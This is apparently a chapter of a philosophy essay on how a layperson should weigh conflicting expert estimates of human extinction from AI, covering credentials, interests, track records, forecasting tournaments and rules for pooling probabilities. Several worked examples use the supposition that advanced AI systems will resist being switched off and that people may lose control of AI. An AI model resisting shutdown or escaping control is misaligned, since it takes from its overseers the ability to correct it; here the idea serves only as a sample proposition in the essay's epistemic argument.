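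Credentials would be more useful if the layperson knew which kind was relevant. Authors of machine learning papers understand how engineers build and train AI systems, and they have the best claim to know what current methods can do. They are also the largest candidate group, and most of them don't earn a living from work on AI risk. But reviewers accept a paper because it advances machine learning, without checking whether its author can foresee how societies will respond to a dangerous technology.

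AI safety specialists have studied the risk of catastrophe directly, and they know some arguments about loss of control that, according to Field's evidence, many other researchers have never heard of. Goldman distinguishes a strong and a weak sense of "expert". Experts in the strong sense must have mostly true beliefs about their field's main questions, while experts in the weak sense need only a thorough knowledge of the evidence and of what prominent researchers make of it. Safety specialists are clearly experts in the weak sense, but whether they are experts in the strong sense depends on whether they are right about the danger, which is what the layperson wants to know. Their field also recruits people who are already worried, and those people then evaluate later recruits.

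Trained forecasters know less about AI than either group, but they are the only ones who earn their standing by making accurate predictions. They also have practice at turning vague concern into a probability, which people don't learn from a machine learning degree. Their track records are limited evidence of how well they can predict an AI catastrophe, because the questions they forecast usually resolve within a few years and concern familiar kinds of events, such as elections.

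Croce's *Expert-Oriented Abilities vs. Novice-Oriented Abilities* defines an expert partly by the ability to raise new questions in a field and look for the best answers. By that standard, each group has expertise in part of the problem. In the earlier breakdown of C's 50%, machine learning researchers are best qualified to judge the chance that someone builds superhuman AI, and safety specialists the chance that people lose control of it. Neither group is particularly qualified to judge whether everyone would then die. Forecasters may be best qualified to judge whether all three figures are overconfident.

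None of the three groups has expertise in the whole estimate. If the layperson had to rely on one, safety specialists would be the best choice for judging how an AI catastrophe might happen, and forecasters would be a better choice for judging how likely it is. C's charity work gives C an advantage on the first question, but neither researcher's credentials include a forecasting record.

### Counting the experts on each side

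The layperson could ask how many other experts agree with A and how many with C. Goldman uses Bayes' theorem to argue that this can mislead her, because people who merely repeat a leader's view add no evidence.

Take the claim that advanced AI systems will resist being switched off. Suppose C would assert it with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.4 if it were false. The ratio of these two probabilities is 2, so C's word doubles the odds of the claim. If a second person agrees, the ratio for the two opinions together is

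(0.8 ÷ 0.4) × (chance of agreeing with C if the claim is true ÷ chance of agreeing with C if it is false).

A devoted student who believes whatever C says will agree whether C is right or wrong, so both chances are 1 and the ratio stays at 2. It also stays at 2 if the student agrees with C only 80% of the time, as long as that figure is the same in both cases. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. A colleague who agrees with C 90% of the time when C is right, and 60% of the time when C is wrong, raises the ratio to 3. She can still take C's work into account, for example by listening to C's reasons, thinking of objections C had missed, and finding that those objections fail.

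In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2006) rejects the general principle that opinions add nothing if they aren't independent, and says that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. According to Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Goldman assumes that the probabilities stay fixed when the layperson learns that someone follows the expert. People can be good judges of weather forecasters without knowing anything about the weather. If they follow a forecaster because of a good record, their trust is evidence that the forecaster is reliable.

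Suppose the layperson thinks there is a 50% chance that C is a good judge, who is right 90% of the time, and a 50% chance that C is no better than a coin toss. She should then expect C to be right 70% of the time, so C's word multiplies the odds of whatever C claims by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. Now suppose she learns that a well-informed acquaintance has decided to believe whatever C says on the subject. The acquaintance would have done this with a probability of 60% if C were a good judge, and 20% if not. The acquaintance's decision, made without thinking about AI at all, raises the chance that C is a good judge from 50% to 75%. She should now expect C to be right 80% of the time, so C's word multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4.

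Goldman could accept this result. In the example, the acquaintance has about a 46% chance of sharing C's opinion if it is true and 27% if it is false, so she meets his condition for adding evidence. The two philosophers differ more over how often real followers are like her. Goldman imagines a guru whose disciples would believe anything, and Coady imagines sensible people who have checked a record.

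Coady also recognizes that the number of people who hold a view can mislead, and discusses what economists call information cascades. In a cascade, people choose one after another and copy those who chose earlier, so later choices may add no new evidence. In *Belief dependence*, Barnett (2019) proposes a related test. If the layperson could have predicted with certainty that a group would agree, the group's shared opinion counts for no more than one member's opinion would alone.

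To apply the test to A and C, the layperson needs to know something about how their supporters formed their views. Some of C's supporters may have joined the safety field because C's writing persuaded them, and some of A's may have picked up their colleagues' impatience with talk of doom. The layperson can look up who trained with whom and who shares an employer, but Levy doubts that this is enough. Scientists rightly depend on each other, and an outsider can't easily tell healthy trust from groupthink.

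She also has to check what the people she is counting agreed to. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. She can't assume that the signers agree with C, because A could have signed it too. A 1% chance of human extinction would be reason enough to make prevention a priority.

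Even if the layperson had a proper count, Goldman would not treat a modest majority as decisive. He says he would not advise a novice to believe creationists if they outnumbered evolutionary biologists, because a smaller group can be more reliable and its members more independent. Numbers are most useful when nearly all the independent experts agree, which is not the case with A and C.

### Interests on both sides

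If only one of two experts has a reason to mislead, Goldman thinks a novice with nothing else to go on should trust the one who doesn't. He cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 5% of the reports funded by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38% of those funded by nonprofits. A patient who knows this should be less persuaded by a favourable report that a company funded, although the gap doesn't prove dishonesty, since companies may choose to fund studies of their more promising drugs.

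A has an obvious interest in reassuring people. If governments concluded that AI might kill everyone, they could restrict A's employer, and A's shares would lose value. A may also find it unpleasant to believe that their work is dangerous. As Goldman points out, interests can distort sincere opinions, so A could be biased without lying.

C has interests too. The charity exists because donors believe AI could be catastrophic, and C's salary and reputation would suffer if they stopped believing it. Someone who has spent fifteen years warning about a danger would also find it hard to say it was minor. Goldman notes that a whole research community may exaggerate its evidence to attract funding, and that novices will have trouble detecting this. This applies to safety researchers who need donors as well as to companies that need investors.

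The layperson can allow for interests by asking how surprising each statement is, given who made it. To illustrate, suppose that someone in A's position would call the risk low 95% of the time if it were low, and 80% of the time if it were high. Reassurance from A then multiplies the odds that the risk is low by 95/80, or about 1.2, whereas a warning from A would multiply the odds that it is high by 20/5, or 4. If C's interests are equally strong in the other direction, C's warning multiplies the odds that the risk is high by about 1.2, and reassurance from C would multiply the odds that it is low by 4. A statement that goes against the speaker's interests therefore deserves more attention, but neither A nor C has made one.

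Some people in AI have given up money or position to warn about its dangers. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about them. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, though he expected refusing to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped its threat to take back departing employees' shares, but he didn't know it would when he refused. Such sacrifices are good evidence of sincerity, and they count against the suspicion that the warnings are only marketing.

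They are much weaker evidence that the warnings are correct, since people have also given up fortunes for false beliefs. News reports are also selective, covering employees who resign in alarm but not colleagues who look at the same evidence and stay. A person's interests can change too. Kokotajlo went on to found an organization that forecasts the effects of AI, so his later warnings no longer go against his professional interests as his resignation did.

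It isn't always clear which way an expert's interests might bias them. Some critics suspect AI companies of talking about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful, or because strict rules would burden smaller competitors. If they are right, a warning from a company executive is less surprising than it seems, and a reassuring statement from A is less suspect. Levy observes that climate sceptics accuse climate scientists of chasing grants, just as scientists accuse sceptics of taking industry money. He doesn't think the two sides are equally compromised, but he thinks a novice who doesn't know whom to trust can't reliably compare them. In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero (2016) asks what a layperson should do if all the experts may be biased, and suggests that she is often in this position.

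The evidence about interests gives the layperson reason to discount both A and C. It would be a reason to favour one of them only if the layperson found a clear difference, for example if C had no financial stake and had already reached the same conclusion while working for A's company.

### Track records

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, because a statement that only experts can assess today may become easy for anyone to check later, as in the earlier example of the comet. An expert who repeatedly gets such statements right must know something other people don't. That expert's students also deserve some trust, because they have probably learned the same methods.

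People can check predictions about the next few years of AI this way, but not forecasts of extinction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which later organized the discussions between worried and sceptical forecasters, held a tournament on threats to humanity. Its participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on particular risks. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%.

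The tournament also included near-term questions, and by 2025 enough of these had resolved for the institute to score them. Three concerned tests of AI models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Another was about AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

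| Result AI had reached by mid-2025 | Probability from superforecasters in 2022 | Probability from AI experts in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters more so. On each question, the AI experts gave the actual result between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. All four results came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so the layperson can't treat them as independent and multiply these ratios together, which would favour the AI experts by about 65 to 1. Someone who was simply enthusiastic about AI would have done well on all four questions.

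The wider results don't support C, though the table might seem to because the AI experts also gave higher estimates of extinction risk. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all the near-term questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology. The institute found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on these questions and their long-term estimates of risk. Both worried and unworried participants had good records, so a layperson who followed the most accurate forecasters would still have to choose between their estimates.

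Success at short-term forecasting also may not carry over to predicting extinction, because being right about AI progress supports only one part of an extinction estimate. Suppose A reached 1% by multiplying a 20% chance of superhuman AI by a 25% chance of losing control of it and a 20% chance that everyone then dies. If A concedes that C was right about progress and raises the first figure to 90%, A's estimate becomes 4.5%. Almost all of their remaining disagreement is about whether people would lose control of the AI and what would happen if they did, and the tournament's questions about test scores provide very little evidence on either.

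Waiting to see which expert is right doesn't help much either. If the danger is spread evenly over the 74 years to 2100, C's 50% implies a 96.3% chance that humanity survives the first four years, and A's 1% implies a 99.95% chance. Surviving those four years would therefore raise the odds in favour of A's estimate by only about 4%. If C expects the danger to begin later, it would be no evidence for either estimate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Its example is forecasts of when AI will match human abilities, and forecasts of extinction are even harder to test.

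### Eliezer Yudkowsky's record

Some laypeople defer to one particular person. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued that many people concerned about AI were giving too much weight to Eliezer Yudkowsky's very high risk estimates. He said that anyone who adopts Yudkowsky's level of alarm on trust should look at Yudkowsky's earlier predictions about dramatic new technologies. He didn't claim that this record refuted Yudkowsky's arguments, which readers could still assess for themselves.

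Garfinkel found Yudkowsky's record of predictions mixed at best. In 1999 Yudkowsky gave humanity no more than a 30% chance of survival and expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. A couple of years later he thought his own small institute might build an AI more capable than humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he argued that a small project might suddenly produce an AI that overtook the rest of the world, without needing enormous computing power. Progress since then has been more gradual than he suggested, with several large companies spending heavily on computers.

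Defenders replied that Yudkowsky was about twenty when he made the earliest predictions and had long since disowned them. He has said he began to worry about AI because he discovered his mistakes in that period. Their reply is a fair reason to discount the nanotechnology forecast, but it doesn't apply to the 2008 debate, when he was nearly thirty.

A second reply was that Garfinkel had picked out Yudkowsky's failures and left out his successes. Yudkowsky took the possibility of dangerous AI seriously when very few academics did, and many academics have since come to agree that it deserves attention. A fair score would need to cover all his predictions, including the cautious ones that have been forgotten. It would also need to compare him with other people, since almost everyone who wrote about AI in 2008 failed to foresee how language models would develop.

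Sceptics have made poor predictions too. In an interview in early 2022, LeCun said that a model trained only on text, however large, would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots were correctly answering questions about situations like this. A layperson who counts Yudkowsky's errors against the case for high risk should also count LeCun's error against the case for low risk.

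Garfinkel's argument succeeds against people who accept a near-certainty of doom because they think Yudkowsky is uniquely far-sighted. They need evidence that he is, and his record doesn't provide it. But the argument doesn't help the layperson much with C, who may have made none of these predictions, and it doesn't show that A is any better at forecasting.

### Choosing the expert who already seemed right

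The most tempting way for the layperson to choose an expert is to pick one whose conclusion she already agrees with. She thinks the off switch will keep people safe and puts the risk at 2%. She reads A, finds A sensible, and adopts A's 1%. If asked why she is so confident, she says that a leading researcher thinks so. But she chose A because of the off-switch argument, so A's word makes that argument more respectable without giving her any more reason to believe it.

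Worsnip calls it a clear case of motivated reasoning to choose experts because they hold the view one already wanted to reach. A layperson can make the same choice without wanting the view to be true. She may dread extinction and choose expert A only because A's view seems more plausible to her. Preemption rules out the choice in either case, because A's word is supposed to replace her own reasons, and here she uses those reasons to decide whose word to accept. A's word is also supposed to give her the same reason for belief whatever A concludes, so if she would have dropped A for putting the risk at 50%, A's authority never persuaded her. If laypeople chose experts this way, two with opposite opinions could each find an authority who agreed with her, and neither would ever have to change her mind.

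Defenders of the total-evidence view can be more lenient. A person may reasonably trust a speaker less for making a surprising claim, as when a stranger reports seeing a tiger in the supermarket. The layperson's own reasons are part of her evidence, so they may affect how reliable she takes A and C to be, as long as she does not count them twice.

Suppose she gives a 10% chance to the claim that AI systems will resist being switched off. She thinks A and C each have a 50% chance of being a good judge, who is right 90% of the time, and a 50% chance of being no better than a coin flip. She also thinks their errors are independent. A rejects the claim and C accepts it. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that A is a good judge rises from 50% to about 60%, while the probability for C falls from 50% to about 21%. She is entitled to trust A more and C much less, but her credence in the claim should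 stay at 10%, because the two opinions were equally strong evidence in opposite directions.

She would be wrong to treat A's higher rating as new evidence and weigh the two opinions again. Her credence would drop to about 5%, although she has learned nothing new. She would also be wrong to adopt A's answer outright just because A now seems more reliable. A seems more reliable only because A agrees with her, and that agreement counts for no more than her own judgment did to begin with.

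Her opinions can also influence the choice indirectly, through Goldman's five sources. If she already finds the danger far-fetched, she may regard C's salary as a conflict of interest and A's shares as a normal part of working in the industry. Someone who already fears AI may do the reverse. Levy thinks people mostly use such criteria this way, to extend their existing trust to new sources. He goes too far if he means that people can't judge any evidence independently of that trust, because anyone can check whether a dated forecast came true. But the evidence that is easiest to check distinguishes least between A and C.

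One precaution is to judge the researchers before learning what they concluded. A friend could show the layperson only each researcher's training, employer, funding and past forecasts. If she has already seen the estimates, she can imagine them swapped, with A at 50% and C at 1%, and ask whether she would still prefer the same person. In this case she would be comparing a shareholder with the director of a charity. They have the same degree and neither has a forecasting record, so she would have little reason to adopt one estimate and ignore the other.

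## Averaging the experts' estimates

A layperson who can't justify adopting one researcher's estimate can pool all three, which means combining them into one probability by a fixed rule. Pooling is easier than the Bayesian calculation because she doesn't have to guess what the researchers believed before they studied AI. But she still has to choose a rule and decide whose estimates to include. For estimates of 1%, 10% and 50%, the common rules give results from about 9% to 20%.

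### Three pooling rules

To calculate a weighted arithmetic mean, the layperson multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds up the results. The weights must sum to 1, so for three researchers the formula is

pooled probability = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃.

With equal weights, she gets (1% + 10% + 50%) ÷ 3, or about 20.3%. If she trusted B twice as much as each of the others, the weights would be ¼, ½ and ¼, and the result would be about 17.8%.

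The median is the middle estimate, here B's 10%. When the number of estimates is even, it is the mean of the middle two.

For the geometric mean of odds, she converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds together and takes the *n*th root, where *n* is the number of experts:

pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/*n*).

The three researchers' odds are 1/99, 1/9 and 1. Their product is 1/891, and its cube root is about 1/9.6, which is a probability of 9.4%. The Bayesian method gave the same figure when all three researchers counted as a single source.

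The rules differ most when someone gives an extreme estimate. Suppose a fourth researcher joins the other three.

| Estimates | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10%, 50% | 20.3% | 10% | 9.4% |
| The same, plus one in a million | 15.3% | 5.5% | 0.6% |
| The same, plus 99% | 40% | 30% | 36.6% |

If the newcomer said one in a thousand instead of one in a million, the arithmetic mean would still be 15.3% and the median would still be 5.5%, but the geometric mean of odds would rise from 0.6% to 3.2%. If the newcomer said exactly zero, the geometric mean would be zero, whatever the others thought.

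Whether this sensitivity is good depends on the source of the extreme estimate. A researcher who had found a near-proof that AI can't escape human control might have reason to say one in a million rather than one in a thousand. But someone who calls the risk "effectively zero" may only mean that it isn't worth worrying about. If the layperson records that as one in a million, her choice of number cuts the pooled estimate to about a sixteenth of what it was.

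### What each rule keeps and loses

Theorists often compare pooling rules by listing properties that a good rule should have and checking which rules have them. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) discusses two that seem hard to object to. Unanimity preservation requires that if everyone has the same opinions, the pooled opinions are the same too. Eventwise independence requires the pooled probability of an event to depend only on the probabilities that people give to that event. When there are more than two possible outcomes, weighted arithmetic means are the only rules with both properties.

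To see how the other rules fall short, suppose the researchers split survival into futures where people control AI and futures where they have lost control of it. The geometric rule takes the geometric mean of the researchers' three probabilities for each outcome and scales the results so they add up to 100%. With only two outcomes, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds.

| Outcome by 2100 | A | B | C | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric rule |
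|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 1% | 10% | 50% | 20.3% | 10% | 11.6% |
| Survival without control | 4% | 50% | 30% | 28.0% | 30% | 26.5% |
| Survival with control | 95% | 40% | 20% | 51.7% | 40% | 61.9% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |

The medians add up to only 80%, so they aren't a possible set of credences. The geometric rule's figures add up to 100%, but its figure for extinction has risen from 9.4% to 11.6%, although nobody has changed their mind about extinction. Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, describe two forecasters who both think there is a 50% chance of no rain. Because they disagree about whether any rain would be heavy or light, the geometric rule puts the chance of no rain slightly above 50%.

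The arithmetic mean has a different weakness, which is that the result depends on whether the layperson averages the estimates before or after updating on news. Suppose the experts all agree that a piece of news is three times as likely if humanity will go extinct as if it will survive. Their estimates rise to 2.9%, 25% and 75%, with a mean of 34.3%. But if the layperson averages the old estimates first and then updates their mean of 20.3% on the same news, she gets 43.4%. The geometric mean of odds is 23.8% in either order. Theorists call this property external Bayesianity, and Dietrich and List value it partly because without it someone could influence the result by choosing when to release the news. On a single yes/no question with an odd number of experts, the median has it too, and here it would be 25% in either order.

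Elkin and Pettigrew doubt that losing this property is a serious fault. They imagine two equally expert racegoers who disagree about whether a horse won yesterday and then read that it did. The one who was right arguably deserves more weight in predicting today's race. If the weights change to reflect this, the order of averaging and updating no longer matters.

The layperson needs to make the same adjustment when she breaks an extinction estimate into steps. In the earlier examples, C gave a 90% chance of superhuman AI, an 80% chance of then losing control and a 70% chance that everyone would then die, while A gave 20%, 25% and 20%. If she averages their figures at each step and multiplies the averages, she gets 55% × 52.5% × 45%, or about 13%. If she averages their final estimates, she gets about 26%. Elkin and Pettigrew report a theorem by Howard Raiffa that explains the discrepancy. The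 second and third steps matter only if someone builds superhuman AI, which C considered much more likely than A did. By Raiffa's formula, C's weight at the second step should therefore rise from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. If she adjusts the weights this way at every step, both methods give about 26%.

Dietrich and List conclude that the arithmetic mean is defensible as a fair representation of everyone's views, but not as a way of tracking the evidence. For that purpose they favour the geometric rule when people have the same information, and multiplication when each person has separate information. Researchers A, B and C know one another's arguments, so their information is closer to shared than separate. On this view, the layperson should report the arithmetic mean, 20.3%, if someone asks for a fair summary of the three opinions, but the geometric result, 9.4%, is the better starting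 point for her own credence.

### Extremizing

Averaging can produce an estimate that is too cautious. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) gives the example of a basket containing a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone picks a coin at random, and two forecasters each see one flip come up heads. Each correctly concludes that the coin has a 2/3 chance of being two-headed. If they saw the same flip, 2/3 is also the best pooled estimate. But if they saw different flips, the coin has come up heads twice, and the best pooled estimate is 4/5.

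Extremizing corrects for this by pushing a pooled probability away from 50%. A common method is to raise the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. In the coin example, each forecaster's odds are 2 to 1, and squaring them gives 4 to 1, or a probability of 4/5.

Random error is another reason to extremize an arithmetic mean. A forecaster whose best estimate is 1% can easily say 5% by mistake, but can't go more than one percentage point too low, so careless answers tend to pull the mean towards 50%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) notes that this doesn't happen to the median, and arguably doesn't happen to the average of log odds, which is equivalent to the geometric mean of odds.

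Extremizing often works in practice. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes geometric pooling followed by extremizing as one of the best methods. But the right amount of extremizing depends on how much the experts' information overlaps, and two forecasters who saw the same flip shouldn't extremize at all. The three AI researchers have read the same papers and heard the same arguments, so the coin example gives little reason to push their pooled estimate further from 50%.

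The choice of power also has a large effect. Squaring the pooled odds of 1/9.6 reduces the extinction estimate from 9.4% to 1.1%, and cubing them reduces it to 0.1%. Cubing treats the researchers as completely independent and as having all started at 50%, which is why the Bayesian calculation with those assumptions also gave 0.1%. On questions that resolve quickly, forecasters can test different powers against the results. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* still counts the freedom to choose a power as a reason for scepticism, and for extinction there are no results to test the chosen power against.

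Even the direction of the push is debatable. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* argues that forecasters should push a pooled estimate away from the base rate (how often such events normally happen) rather than from 50%. If the layperson takes the base rate to be 1%, the pooled estimate of 9.4% has about ten times the base odds. Squaring that ratio raises the estimate to 52%, whereas pushing away from 50% by squaring the pooled odds lowers it to 1.1%.

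On several data sets, the method in that paper made the average less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases, and much more often when the estimates fell on both sides of the base rate. Nobody knows the base rate for extinction by AI, and the researchers are far from independent, so I think the layperson should use the pooled estimate without adjusting it.

### How accurate averages are

The best-known evidence for averaging comes from a guessing competition at a livestock fair. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton analysed 787 guesses at how much an ox would weigh after slaughter. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, only 9 pounds above the true weight of 1,198 pounds, while half the entrants missed by about 36 pounds or more.

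Forecasting researchers have tested pooled probabilities mainly on questions about world affairs. In 2014 Satopää and colleagues compared several pooling rules on 69 geopolitical questions, using forecasts from about 1,300 people. The geometric mean of odds was more accurate than the arithmetic mean or the median, and an extremized version was more accurate still. The team also cites work by Barbara Mellers and others showing that extremizing can improve pooled forecasts of international events.

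Averages do well partly because people often err in opposite directions. Some of Galton's entrants guessed too high and others too low, and many of their errors cancelled out. Errors can't cancel on a single yes/no question, because the outcome counts as either 0 or 1 and any errors are in the same direction. But they can still cancel over many questions.

Suppose two events both happen. One forecaster had given them probabilities of 90% and 30%, and another had given them 30% and 90%. Each forecaster has an average squared error of 0.25. Averaging their forecasts gives 60% for each event, with a squared error of 0.16. The average is more accurate overall than either forecaster, even though the first was closer on one event and the second was closer on the other.

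Extinction is a single question, so the errors can't balance out across many questions. If humanity survives to 2100, A's 1% and B's 10% will both have been closer to the truth than the arithmetic mean of 20.3%. If it doesn't, the mean will have been closer than A's and B's estimates, but C's 50% will have been closer still.

Still, the arithmetic mean's squared error is mathematically guaranteed never to be larger than the average of the individual squared errors. If humanity survives, the mean's squared error is 0.041, compared with an average of 0.087 for the researchers. If humanity doesn't survive, the figures are 0.635 and 0.680. A layperson who has no good reason to prefer one researcher, and would otherwise pick one at random, should therefore expect a smaller squared error from averaging, however likely she thinks extinction is. But the mean, 20.3%, could be far from the right answer.

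Averaging also can't remove an error that everyone shares. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and AI experts both underestimated AI progress, so averaging their forecasts could not have corrected the mistake. Geopolitical forecasters get frequent results that can expose a shared bias, so organizers can correct for it or give more weight to the people who avoid it. If AI researchers share a bias about extinction, no result will reveal it in time to correct it.

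### Gallow's theorem

Averaging may seem to express full trust in every expert. J. Dmitri Gallow proved that it can't. Gallow (2018), in *No one can serve two epistemic masters*, considers two weather forecasters, Al and Bert, but they could just as well be forecasting extinction. Before hearing either forecast, a layperson might want all of the following to be true:

- If she hears only Al's forecast, she will adopt it.
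- If she hears only Bert's forecast, she will adopt it.
- If she hears both, she will adopt a weighted average of them, with fixed weights that are both above zero.
- She allows that the two forecasts may differ.

Nobody whose credences obey the laws of probability can satisfy all four. To see why, suppose that 50% is the highest forecast Al or Bert might give, and that Al says 50%. Bert can't have said anything higher, so suppose he is equally likely to have said 50% or 10%. The average of the two forecasts is then either 50% or 30%. The layperson hasn't heard Bert's forecast yet, so her credence should be halfway between these averages, at 40%. But if she adopts Al's forecast, her credence has to be 50%.

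Other numbers lead to the same contradiction. As long as Bert might say less than 50% when Al says 50%, some of the possible averages are below 50% and none are above it. The layperson can avoid this only if she is certain that whenever one of them says 50%, the other does too. With those cases set aside, the same reasoning applies to the next-highest forecast, and so on down the list, so she must be certain that Al and Bert never disagree. A blog post called *How to serve two epistemic masters* gives a similar informal argument, and Gallow has a more general proof that also covers an unlimited range of forecasts.

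The reason is that an unusually high forecast is evidence about the person who made it. When Al says 50%, she expects Bert to say 30% on average. If she is going to give Bert's opinion any weight, she should allow for the chance that Al's forecast is too high even before she hears Bert's.

Switching to the geometric mean of odds doesn't remove the contradiction. The pooled forecast for 50% and 10% would be 25%, so her credence on hearing Al would be 37.5%. Wroński and Gyenis (2024) prove that when there is a finite number of possible forecasts, the contradiction arises for every rule whose result falls strictly between two differing forecasts. Rules whose results can fall outside the range of the two forecasts, such as Bayesian multiplication, sometimes avoid it.

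The theorem is compatible with averaging estimates the layperson has already read. She can consistently know all three researchers' figures and have a credence of 20.3%. But averaging conflicts with what preemption requires when she has heard only one expert. Suppose she has read only C's estimate of 50%, but knows that A has also made one and intends to average the two. If she thinks A's figure is probably lower, her credence should already be below the 50% that preemption requires. Gallow prefers to give up the assumption that she should fully defer to each expert separately.

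She can still defer fully if one expert knows everything the other knows and more. Suppose Al has seen all of Bert's evidence as well as a new experiment. Bert says 10%. Given Bert's forecast, there is a one-in-five chance that the experiment has led Al to say 46% and a four-in-five chance that it has led him to say 1%. Weighted by those chances, Al's possible forecasts average 10%, so she can adopt Bert's 10% if she hears only Bert. If she then hears Al, she can switch to Al's forecast and ignore Bert's. This is coherent because she no longer averages the two. Elkin and Pettigrew give the example of an intelligence chief who reads every officer's reports, while each officer reads only some of them. They see nothing wrong with treating the chief's opinion as the whole group's.

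A layperson can use this reasoning when a researcher revises an estimate after learning more, since the new estimate is based on all the evidence used for the old one. It doesn't help her choose between A and C, because she has no reason to think that either has all of the other's evidence and more.

The conflict almost disappears when experts rarely disagree. In one of Wroński and Gyenis's examples, two forecasters differ only 4% of the time. Someone who averages their estimates after hearing both can adopt the first forecaster's exact figure when hearing only the first, and stay within 0.2 percentage points of the second's when hearing only the second. People who estimate extinction risk disagree far too often for this example to apply to them.

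### Who belongs in the pool

When a layperson combines experts' estimates, the choice of which estimates to include can matter more than the rule for combining them. The AI Impacts survey and the 2026 summit survey asked about much the same outcome.

| Pool | Median | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents | 10% | 18.3% |
| Summit attendees | 25% | 34% |

The mean is about 1.8 times the median for the AI Impacts respondents and about 1.4 times the median for the summit attendees. The attendees' median is 2.5 times the respondents' median, and their mean is about 1.9 times the respondents' mean. The real difference between the groups may be larger, because only the summit's question stopped at 2100.

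Combining the two surveys doesn't avoid the choice. If the layperson pools all 1,639 people and counts each opinion equally, the mean is 18.9%, because the AI Impacts respondents outnumber the attendees by about 27 to 1. If she gives each group equal weight, the mean is about 26%, but each attendee's opinion then counts about 27 times as much as an AI Impacts respondent's. She can't determine the right weight from the estimates.

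When the pool is small, an organizer could also move the result a long way by inviting one more person. If a colleague who agrees with C joins the three researchers, the median rises from 10% to 30%, while the geometric mean of odds rises only from 9.4% to 15.5%. If a colleague who agrees with A joins instead, the median falls to 5.5%. The median has a reputation for stability because it ignores how extreme the outermost estimates are, but it can still shift sharply when someone joins a small pool.

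Averaging lets the layperson avoid choosing one expert, but she still has to decide what expertise is relevant. She can protect herself against her own bias by deciding who qualifies before she looks up their estimates. Even then, she would need a reason to prefer machine learning researchers, safety specialists or trained forecasters.

### Whether a pooled estimate can be an authority

If a pooled estimate is more reliable than any single expert, a preemptionist might say that the estimate should replace the layperson's own reasons. The track-record argument seems to support this, because it implies that a layperson should follow whichever source is right more often, however that source reaches its answers. In the example of the two events, the averaged forecast was more accurate than either forecaster's own, so someone who deferred to one of them should have been even more willing to defer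 to the average.

Pooling would also solve the problem that conflicting authorities pose for preemption, because the layperson would defer to a single number. She would give her own argument about the off switch no weight against that number.

One objection is that A, B and C all think 20.3% is wrong, while Zagzebski holds that a layperson should believe what an authority believes. Dietrich and List distinguish a consensus, which everyone adopts as their own opinion, from a compromise, which people use only when they speak or act for the group. If the three researchers met and all came to accept 20.3%, the layperson could defer to their shared belief. When she calculates the figure herself, it is at most a compromise, and the researchers haven't agreed to it.

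I don't think this objection is decisive. A thermometer has no beliefs either, but someone who feels warm should still trust a good thermometer over their own impression. If a particular rule for combining a particular group's estimates had predicted thousands of events better than any member of the group, it would be foolish to ignore the rule's results just because no member believed them.

Another objection is that nobody can explain the number. C can say why AI might be hard to control, and A can say why progress might be slow, but neither can give a reason for believing 20.3% in particular. If the layperson thinks of a new argument, she can't tell from the average whether it already reflects that argument. A pooled estimate would therefore fall short of Lackey's standards for an adviser, and it couldn't provide the understanding that Jäger wants from authorities.

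This also weakens Grundmann's case for preemption, which assumes that an authority has already considered the layperson's reasons and weighed them with more skill. Each researcher may have considered the off switch, but they reached very different conclusions about the overall danger. The average reflects all those conclusions but doesn't show which was right.

A pooled estimate of extinction risk has no track record that could make up for its lack of an explanation, as a weather forecast might. The layperson could also have got 9.4%, 10% or 20.3% by pooling the same three researchers' estimates. If she treated each figure as an authority, she would again face conflicting authorities and have to choose between them using her own judgment. She can reasonably use a pooled estimate as evidence or as a summary of what the researchers think, but she has no good reason to let it replace everything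 else she knows.

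## Suspending judgment about the probability

A layperson who distrusts every pooled estimate might say that nobody knows how likely extinction is, and suspend judgment. A juror suspends judgment about a defendant by believing neither that he is guilty nor that he is innocent. It is less obvious how to suspend judgment about a probability, and the ways of doing it have different consequences when the layperson has to support or oppose a policy.

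### Three kinds of suspension

The layperson could suspend judgment in the juror's sense, neither believing nor disbelieving that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. This is compatible with having a precise credence. Someone about to roll a fair die neither believes nor disbelieves that it will land on a five or a six, although her credence is exactly one in three.

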